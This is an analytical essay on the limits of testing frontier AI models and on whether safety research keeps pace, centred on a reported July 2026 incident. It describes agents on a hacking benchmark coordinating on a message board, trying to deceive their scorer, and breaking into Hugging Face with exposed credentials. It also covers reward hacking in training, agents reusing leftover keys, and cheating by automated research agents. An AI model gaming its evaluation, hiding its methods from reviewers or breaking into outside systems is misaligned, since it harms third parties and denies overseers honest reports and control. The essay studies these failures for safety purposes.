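People rely on many things they understand poorly, provided someone has tested them well. A developer that cannot explain how its model works can still give it thousands of tasks, watch what it does, and trust it with similar work. The worry about larger systems is that this trust becomes harder to justify with each generation. The argument has five steps:

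1. A model learns its behaviour, so developers can check that behaviour only by sampling it.
2. The sample covers only some of the situations the model will meet.
3. A more capable model meets new situations and can take actions that were beyond its predecessor.
4. Evidence that the present model is safe is therefore weak evidence about the next one.
5. Meanwhile, the harm a failure could do grows.

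### What a clean test record proves

Engineers can sometimes analyze the code of ordinary software and prove that it will never do a certain thing. Nobody can do this with the parameters of a frontier model, so developers run tests and count the failures.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3000. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time, solve

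(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001.

The developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But the tests don't rule out a rate that would produce 1,000 failures in a million runs, and a popular model reaches a million runs quickly. That many failures might be acceptable if each one means a wrong date in an email, but not if it means an attack on another company. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million runs, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

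Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 small variations each, and the model treats every variation of a scenario alike, the developer effectively has closer to 100 tests. The limit then rises to about 3 per cent.

Test results are also only a reliable guide if real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks are of a kind the tests left out, and the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of those. It will misbehave about 500 times in a million tasks, and running more of the same tests will never reveal the problem.

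The third step is that this untested share grows with capability, because testers can observe restraint only in a model that is able to do harm. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Tests of the early models could not show whether a model would tamper with a company's software, because those models were unable to.

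If customers use a new model mainly to summarise documents, as they did the old one, results from the old model are still a fair guide to most of what the new one will do. The argument against relying on those results applies to the remaining tasks, where a more capable model can also do the most damage.

### Why good training may not carry over

Gaps in testing would matter less if developers had good reason to expect a well-trained model to behave well in every situation. Pachocki regards establishing such an expectation as the fundamental difficulty of alignment. He distinguishes between goal alignment, whether a model tries to accomplish its given goal, and value alignment, whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. A model that is very good at the first but poor at the second may pursue its goal by means its developers would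 never have approved.

He finds a weakness in each of the two main methods of alignment training. Good behavior that developers reward in reinforcement learning may not extend to situations outside training. Suppose developers reward a model for leaving alone any passwords it finds in a company's files. The model may have learned to respect other people's accounts, or only to ignore passwords in places that look like a company's files. Both habits earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the scores which one the model learned. The difference appears only when the model finds a password somewhere else.

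The other method relies on the decent conduct that a model absorbed in pretraining, which may not survive heavy optimisation (extensive further training towards a measured goal). For example, a model might start out inclined not to look for the answer key. On easy tasks, this inclination doesn't reduce its reward. On very hard tasks, in many of the attempts that earn a reward, the model has found some reason why looking was acceptable, and training makes that reasoning more likely. The model may still write about honesty, but it now concludes that looking is acceptable. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

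Both weaknesses could get worse as models improve, because more capable models work in settings less like their training and developers train them harder on more difficult goals. Neither result is inevitable, since developers can cover more situations in training and combine the two methods. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra benefited from advances OpenAI had pursued for a long time. He warns only that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

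### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of alignment training failing to carry over. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own inquiry. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

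#### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents were told to use only the named weakness and that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

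It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had also unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its software targets cannot be exploited through the named weakness. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

#### What they did instead

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software store, where other agents found it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. They soon worked out how to get the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they set out to deceive it.

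That project led them to Hugging Face in search of clues about how the scorer worked. One agent found login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and on 11 July hundreds of agents joined an attack on the company's systems. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

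The agents did not need all this effort even to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

#### What the investigators inferred about motive

The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most had several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers.

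Many agents also recorded that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

Some agents still showed restraint. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (tricking or manipulating people), and the first complied. A few agents refused to join the attack at all. So some of what the agents learned in training carried over to this new situation, but not all of it, and nobody had predicted which parts would.

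OpenAI believes the message boards were another case of training carrying over too well. It trains its models to cooperate when it gives them a tool for doing so. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cooperation is usually a good trait, but OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart.

#### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded misconduct directly. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such conduct became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

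This explanation is partly encouraging, because a developer can correct a faulty reward once it finds one. But OpenAI trains on so many tasks that it has trouble ensuring each can be solved as intended. The company learned how common such behaviour had become only after the attack, when it reviewed the agents' reasoning.

#### What the tests would have missed

Both assumptions behind the 3,000-test calculation failed in July. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. A developer that tested its agents only on solvable tasks would have seen very little of this behaviour.

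The agents did not behave independently either. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. By testing one agent at a time, researchers could measure how often a lone agent decides to attack, but they would learn little about how it behaves when hundreds of others are already attacking.

### What remains disputed about the attack

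Early accounts suggested that the agents may not have known they were doing anything wrong, and Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they might not have considered the work cheating. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence because they had access to the agents' reasoning. They found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. But this doesn't show whether an agent that writes "unethical" understands the word in anything like the way a person does.

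OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in, but critics could dispute how unusual it was. Agents had used an earlier message board in May, during training, when they were looking for a missing file. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys the first group had left behind and used them to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. Broken tasks, long assignments and contact with other agents are all common in ordinary work, so the combination may not stay rare for long.

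OpenAI also says that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In tests after the incident, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about its own systems, after improving its monitor with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check them.

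A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If 1,000 of 50,000 agents (2 per cent) would try to break out, such a reduction would still leave ten, and a single agent's message started the main board in July.

The outside inquiry did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. There were so many transcripts that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

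### How much worse a stronger group could do

In his September essay, Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could do far greater damage within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. This is both a view about what such a group could do and a guess about when it might exist.

The first part is credible, because the July agents could already have done more harm than they did. One of them found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided that the ethical risk was too great. An equally capable group with the same access and less restraint could have caused much more damage. The agents were also poorly organised. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait, and sometimes crashed their own machines. A more capable group would probably waste less effort.

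A larger system might also cause serious harm without meaning to. On 4 July, AI agents used OpenAI's shared software store so heavily that it stopped working, though none of them needed it to fail. The same carelessness in a hospital's network or a payments system could hurt people.

On the other hand, a stronger group of agents with similar misalignment would show similar restraint. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and destruction would not have helped most of them. A stronger group would do far greater damage only if the damage helped it reach its goal or if it disregarded side effects on a much larger scale. The evidence on whether newer models share the misalignment is mixed, since Astra did well in OpenAI's own follow-up test but less well in the UK AI Security Institute's.

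The timing is the weakest part of the claim. No measurement links a model's capability to the damage a group of its agents would do, and developers have tightened their controls since July. But those controls protect only the companies that use them, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Amodei's warning is a reasonable basis for precautions in 2027, but it isn't a forecast that such an attack is likely.

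### Drugs and bridges

One objection is that people have always used things they did not fully understand. Doctors have given patients general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still cannot completely explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. They rely on trials and long experience.

The comparison with drug trials supports careful testing more than it supports confidence in larger models. A pharmacy sells the same substance that patients took in the trial, and a new drug needs a new trial even if the company's last drug was safe. Drug trials also have the sampling problem described above. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects fewer than one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after the drug is on sale. Patients also don't pass on bad reactions by persuasion, whereas one AI system could persuade others to behave badly.

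Bridges are a closer analogy to scaling. By 1940, engineers had spent decades building longer and lighter suspension bridges. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, was more slender than its predecessors and collapsed in a moderate wind four months after it opened. The wind set off a twisting motion that engineers had been able to ignore on stiffer bridges. They had built those earlier bridges without understanding them well enough to foresee what would change in this one.

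Engineers kept building bridges. They began testing models of them in wind tunnels and developed a theory of what had gone wrong. People who favour continued AI development can fairly cite this as a success. But the engineers could close the bridge when it began to twist, and nobody was killed. The comparison is less helpful for failures that people cannot contain.

### Larger models that behave better

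Larger models often follow instructions more reliably than smaller ones, and Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol. If this pattern continues, the fourth step of the argument may be too pessimistic. Good results from one generation would then be evidence of a trend, and the next model might well be safer.

The trend is real evidence, but following instructions is not enough when they come from the wrong source. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which is a different skill from following instructions.

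For overall risk to fall, a lower failure rate also has to outweigh the growth in use and in possible damage. Expected harm is the number of runs multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. If the next model fails a tenth as often, but people use it twice as much and each failure does 50 times the damage, expected harm rises tenfold (0.1 × 2 × 50 = 10). If each failure did only five times the damage, expected harm would stay the same. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for frontier models, so better behaviour alone does not show that the risk is falling.

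### Learning from early incidents

Some people find the July attack encouraging because they think a series of small incidents lets developers correct each fault before it becomes dangerous. The attack did limited damage, and OpenAI learned a great deal from it. The company now rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

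This works only if somebody recognises the small incidents as warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some early signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and rebuilt the software store, which incidentally erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

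OpenAI had closed the route that the agents used but had not corrected their tendency to look for one. Its own alarms detected the attack on Hugging Face only on 19 and 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

Developers learn from incidents, and OpenAI's response since August has been much more thorough. But the July case undermines the assumption that they will learn quickly enough from mild incidents. Correcting a fault can also teach a model to hide it, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating. And developers can learn from an incident only if they can still stop the system afterwards, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they always will be able to.

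### Testing without a theory

A related objection is that developers may not need to understand their models if they test them well enough. Pachocki partly agrees. He argues that because there is no satisfactory theory of how training generalises, the ability to check alignment by experiment may matter more than the alignment methods themselves. Developers could also increase capability in small steps, so that each new model differs only slightly from one they have already studied and the earlier evidence applies better to it.

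Small steps would help, but a developer has to know which differences are small. The internal model that drove the attack was comparable in scale to Sol, a publicly available model. The important difference is how much the behaviour changes, which may depend more on the details of later training than on the model's size.

Risk also accumulates over small steps. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an important fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after ten steps is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The figure would be lower if developers found earlier faults along the way.

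Testing an AI system can itself be dangerous. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what safeguards its models would need, and it had removed some safeguards to run the test. Testing whether a system can break out also gives it a chance to do so. As models become more capable, developers need stronger containment around their tests, and they have to be confident in that containment before they know exactly what the models can do.

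Testing without theory is probably good enough for everyday faults, since users will find and report the ones that tests miss. It is much less adequate for rare and very harmful failures, which require an enormous number of tests. Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, because even three million tests without a failure might show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

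### Findings that would change the argument

According to Lawfare, Amodei's standard for research into AI risk is that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". The argument from limited understanding can meet this standard because several possible findings would count against it.

The most direct evidence would be a record of successful predictions. Before releasing a model, a developer could use tests of the previous model to forecast the new one's rate of serious misconduct in several kinds of work, and publish the forecast. Outsiders could then compare it with what happened. If the forecasts were accurate over several generations, including in new kinds of work, the fourth step would be much weaker. If actual rates repeatedly exceeded the forecasts, the argument would be stronger than it is now.

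Researchers could also test how far alignment training generalizes by training a model to refuse several kinds of misconduct and checking whether it also refuses a kind left out of the training. The July agents refused to manipulate people but agreed to break into computers. An explanation of this difference would be progress towards the missing theory if it also correctly predicted what another model would and would not do.

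Investigators could still learn more from the Hugging Face case. METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. Its questions, listed by The Decoder, include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would reliably remove the cause. If investigators traced most of the behaviour to a few thousand badly scored training tasks, and it disappeared when OpenAI corrected them, the attack would look more like an engineering mistake than a warning about larger systems. If it came back in another form after the correction, or appeared suddenly in a model whose training tasks had no such faults, developers would have much less reason to trust what they had learned from earlier models.

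## Whether safety research is keeping pace

Researchers need months to trace an incident to its causes or to find out how far a piece of alignment training generalizes, and developers keep building new models in the meantime. People who ask whether safety research is keeping pace may have different standards in mind. One standard is that the people, money and compute devoted to safety should grow as fast as those devoted to capability. Another is that the safeguards a model needs should exist before the model does. A third is that the list of unsolved problems should get shorter from year to year.

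A company can meet a standard for safety staffing and still fail to have safeguards ready for each new model. It could double its safety staff and still train a model that nobody knows how to monitor. A company with a small staff could have its safeguards ready every time if it held each model back until they were finished. OpenAI has adopted the readiness standard, at least in words. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's ability to understand, align and secure frontier models "must stay ahead".

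### How fast capability is growing

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, have recently doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold in a year. At that rate, if a model has a time horizon of two hours, a model released a year later should have one of 16 hours. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks no longer measure the strongest models well, so this trend could have sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026 without anyone being able to tell.

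Nobody can compare these rates directly with the growth in safety research. An eightfold rise in task length might require more than eight times as many safety researchers if every new ability brings new ways to fail, or no additional ones if one good method works on tasks of any length. It is more informative to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of capability researchers, and safety compute with total compute.

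### Researchers, papers and money

Stephen McAleese, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. By his estimate, another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions in 2025, up from 100 in 2022. McAleese counted organisations known for safety work and had to estimate the number of safety staff at several of them, including the large AI companies. He left out many academics who work on related problems under other names.

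The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022, although the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period. The count is old and weights minor and major papers equally. It also misses companies' unpublished research and the many safety findings that researchers publish only on blogs and forums.

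Charitable funding for safety research is small by the industry's standards. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 19 hours. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because AI companies probably fund much of the world's safety research themselves, and some of Anthropic's spending went toward it. Amodei wrote in September that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number.

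So safety research effort is growing from a low base. These counts can't show whether safety's share is growing too, because most of the missing figures are from the companies that build frontier models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

Amodei's November essay is the source of the reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety work. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. Mathur adds that the additional group includes some senior technical team leaders, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* confirms that its members are technical staff.

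A hundred people would be a sixth of all the technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. But their new projects cover security and monitoring as well as alignment, and McAleese would not have counted much of the security work. For example, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those fixes make a model harder to steal, but they don't help researchers understand the model's goals. The transfers do have an advantage over ordinary hiring, because each one also takes a skilled person away from capability work.

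OpenAI's shift is harder to measure. In August, Heath (2026) reported in TIME that the company had moved resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Some reports have put the amount at 5 to 10 per cent of its compute. In The Deep View's account, Altman told Heath that a significant amount of compute and researchers had gone to alignment research and monitoring, but gave no percentage.

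Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models it watches. Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) points out that this is not 20 per cent of everything the company runs internally. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would take another 5 per cent of the total, and if it used half, another 10 per cent. A shift of 5 to 10 per cent of compute to safety could therefore consist entirely of monitoring, which may prevent the next attack but is closer to security work than to research on why agents attack.

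In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years. It had dissolved the team by May 2024, when Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much compute.

Restricting a dangerous model does not automatically free compute for safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 per cent. Some of the chips may have gone to safety work on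 other models, but most of the compute evidently stayed in use.

Staff numbers are no easier to interpret, because an outsider's count of people on teams with "safety" in the name could fall sharply after a reorganization even if nobody changed jobs. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

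### Whether safeguards are ready in time

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's tests and safeguards were not ready for a model it had trained to work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI caught the problem before a public release and suspended access. It then used the failures to build new tests and to add monitoring that follows a whole course of action.

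The rules were also out of date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report in which it concluded that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Three months later, it delayed its next training run to improve its safeguards. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than any incident.

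OpenAI has since improved a great deal. Its alarms took more than a week to detect the attack on Hugging Face. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action, according to Help Net Security. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. In August many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to environments that met the new standards. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access because, it acknowledged, it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

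The companies met the readiness standard partly by delaying models. That is legitimate, but it also shows that safety work had not kept up with capability on its own. Altman made much the same point in September when he said OpenAI was not in a position to push capabilities much further without progress on alignment and monitorability, according to IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development*.

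### When a study ends after the next model arrives

Suppose a thorough study of a model takes four months and the developer releases a new model every three. Researchers start studying model A the day it comes out and publish in month 4, a month after model B has replaced it. If the developer then needs two months to turn the finding into a change in training, the change is ready in month 6, just as model C comes out. Model D, in month 9, is the first that can benefit. A fault the researchers found in A could therefore persist in B and C even though everyone worked as fast as they could.

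If the researchers could finish the study in two months instead of four, the change would be ready in month 4. That might be in time for the later training of model C, which would bring the correction forward by one generation.

The delay matters most for findings about how a particular model behaves, such as how often it misbehaves or recognises tests, because researchers have to measure these again for every model. Astra had so much more control over its own reasoning than Sol that a careful study of Sol would have been a poor guide to Astra.

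Research methods go out of date more slowly than findings about particular models. A tool for reading activations can work on a new model after researchers recalibrate it, and a test built on an impossible task can be reused because the task is impossible for every model. If researchers can repeat a four-month study in a week because the software already exists, they are never far behind. If anyone proves useful mathematical results about training, those might not go out of date at all.

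A developer's own researchers have an advantage over outsiders because they can start studying a model before its release. An outside group that works at the same speed but gets access on release day will finish behind them by as long as the developer had been using the model internally.

### What is left to solve

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five problems: how to prevent reward hacking, avoid harmful side effects, supervise work that takes too much effort to check in full, let a system explore safely, and make it cope with situations unlike its training. Researchers have made progress on all five but have fully solved none. The attack on Hugging Face involved at least three of them: reward hacking, side effects and an unfamiliar situation.

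The list of safety problems has also grown. In 2016 nobody had to worry about models that recognised when they were being tested, wrote down less of their reasoning than earlier models, or set up a message board to organise a break-in. But a longer list can be a sign of progress, because researchers who looked less carefully would have found fewer problems.

Researchers could instead measure how often known problems occur, and by that standard some safety work is succeeding. Mowshowitz, who thinks the companies' precautions are badly inadequate, concedes in his December reply to Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which hard work and moderate caution reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He doubts whether the same approach will work on much more capable systems.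 Altman, too, said in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* that no laboratory had solved alignment, and that he was nervous to hear that others thought they had solved it well enough to continue training.

### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems could put much more effort into safety research than the few hundred people in the field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can do useful work in the field, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. The study came largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

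#### The experiment

Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), reward hacking, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

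The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model gave honest answers 60 per cent of the time and training raised this to 70 per cent, the method closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. They chose this mean because a real change in behaviour should show up on every benchmark.

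Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not train the model on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also withheld one further benchmark from the agents to check whether an improvement was genuine.

#### The results

For all ten faults, the agents' highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in nearly all tests where another AI tried to provoke it in conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gain did not carry over.

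For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each person received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

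Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted one idea without seeing how it performed, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods are scored with slight randomness, the top score will overstate how good that method is. The agents also relied on people more than the comparison suggests. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used a single approach based on earlier published work, and in a separate run without the survey of existing research, they closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. Their strength seems to be trying variations on known ideas very quickly.

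"Mitigated" is also some way from "solved". In that run on sycophancy, even with the survey, about 71 per cent of the gap remained.

#### Aligning a stronger model

In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This is closer to what developers would need, because Opus 4.8 was the more capable model, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's index to Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

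Two points is about seven weeks of progress at Epoch's rate, so Sonnet was not supervising a model much more capable than itself. It also spent those 60 hours improving results on the same kind of test that produced the final score, whereas Chen and colleagues held out a benchmark in the main experiment. They did not test whether the improvement would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, during which Pachocki expects good conduct to wear away.

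### How much faster research is becoming

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the figure may contain some of their errors. Yet Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would take 74 per cent as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI would have to do at least half of the work.

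| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The last steps matter most, so the lack of a doubling in September is weak evidence about what will happen if Claude's share keeps rising. The table somewhat understates AI's help, because agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It overstates that help in another way, because agents take time and people have to check their work.

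OpenAI reported in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. The three-to-one ratio of agent work to human work at OpenAI therefore does not mean research goes four times as fast.

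Automation also speeds up capability research, and may speed it up more. If AI could do 75 per cent of the work on capability but only 50 per cent on safety, capability research could go four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. Pachocki's point about skills that are easy to measure makes this plausible, and Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to correct them would need many long runs.

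### Checking work that people may not understand

Even if AI systems produce safety research quickly, someone has to decide whether it is right. The plan many developers have in mind is for people and one generation of AI to work out how to align the next, which then helps align its successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this plan could fail. An AI doing the research might deliberately sabotage it, or people and AI together might fail to find a solution, though they would at least know they had failed.

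Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about a failure that could happen without bad intentions. Important parts of alignment research, such as judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. An AI system doing this work might make the same mistake repeatedly, and both the people and the other AI systems reviewing it might miss the mistake. The developer would then release an unsafe model, sincerely believing it was safe.

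The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues produced 1,601 methods, which gives an idea of how much there would be to check. A person who spent one hour on each would need 40 working weeks, and the agents would have moved on to other work long before then. Chen and colleagues therefore used AI reviewers. Before training began, one reviewer checked each method's code against the rules, and another checked that the code matched the method's written description. The agents could not rewrite the description after seeing the results.

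A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent submitted the same method again, hoping to score higher by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating or error that it tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

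The main reason to think the problem is manageable is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A mathematician can verify a proof that took years to find. In the experiment, a reviewer could use a benchmark the agents had never seen to check whether a method reduced deception, without understanding why it did. This argument works for the ten faults in the study, but it is much less convincing for a method meant to stop a model from hiding its intentions, because the test results could look clean whether or not the method worked. When they worked with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model better at recognising tests. This removes one way of being misled, but it depends on their ability to measure that recognition.

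### Safety work that also makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps bring more powerful products to market. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, came partly from safety researchers. It later helped turn text predictors into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in 2023 that it had probably sped up AI only slightly, because others would soon have found it. He also argued that work on harder alignment problems needed it as a foundation.

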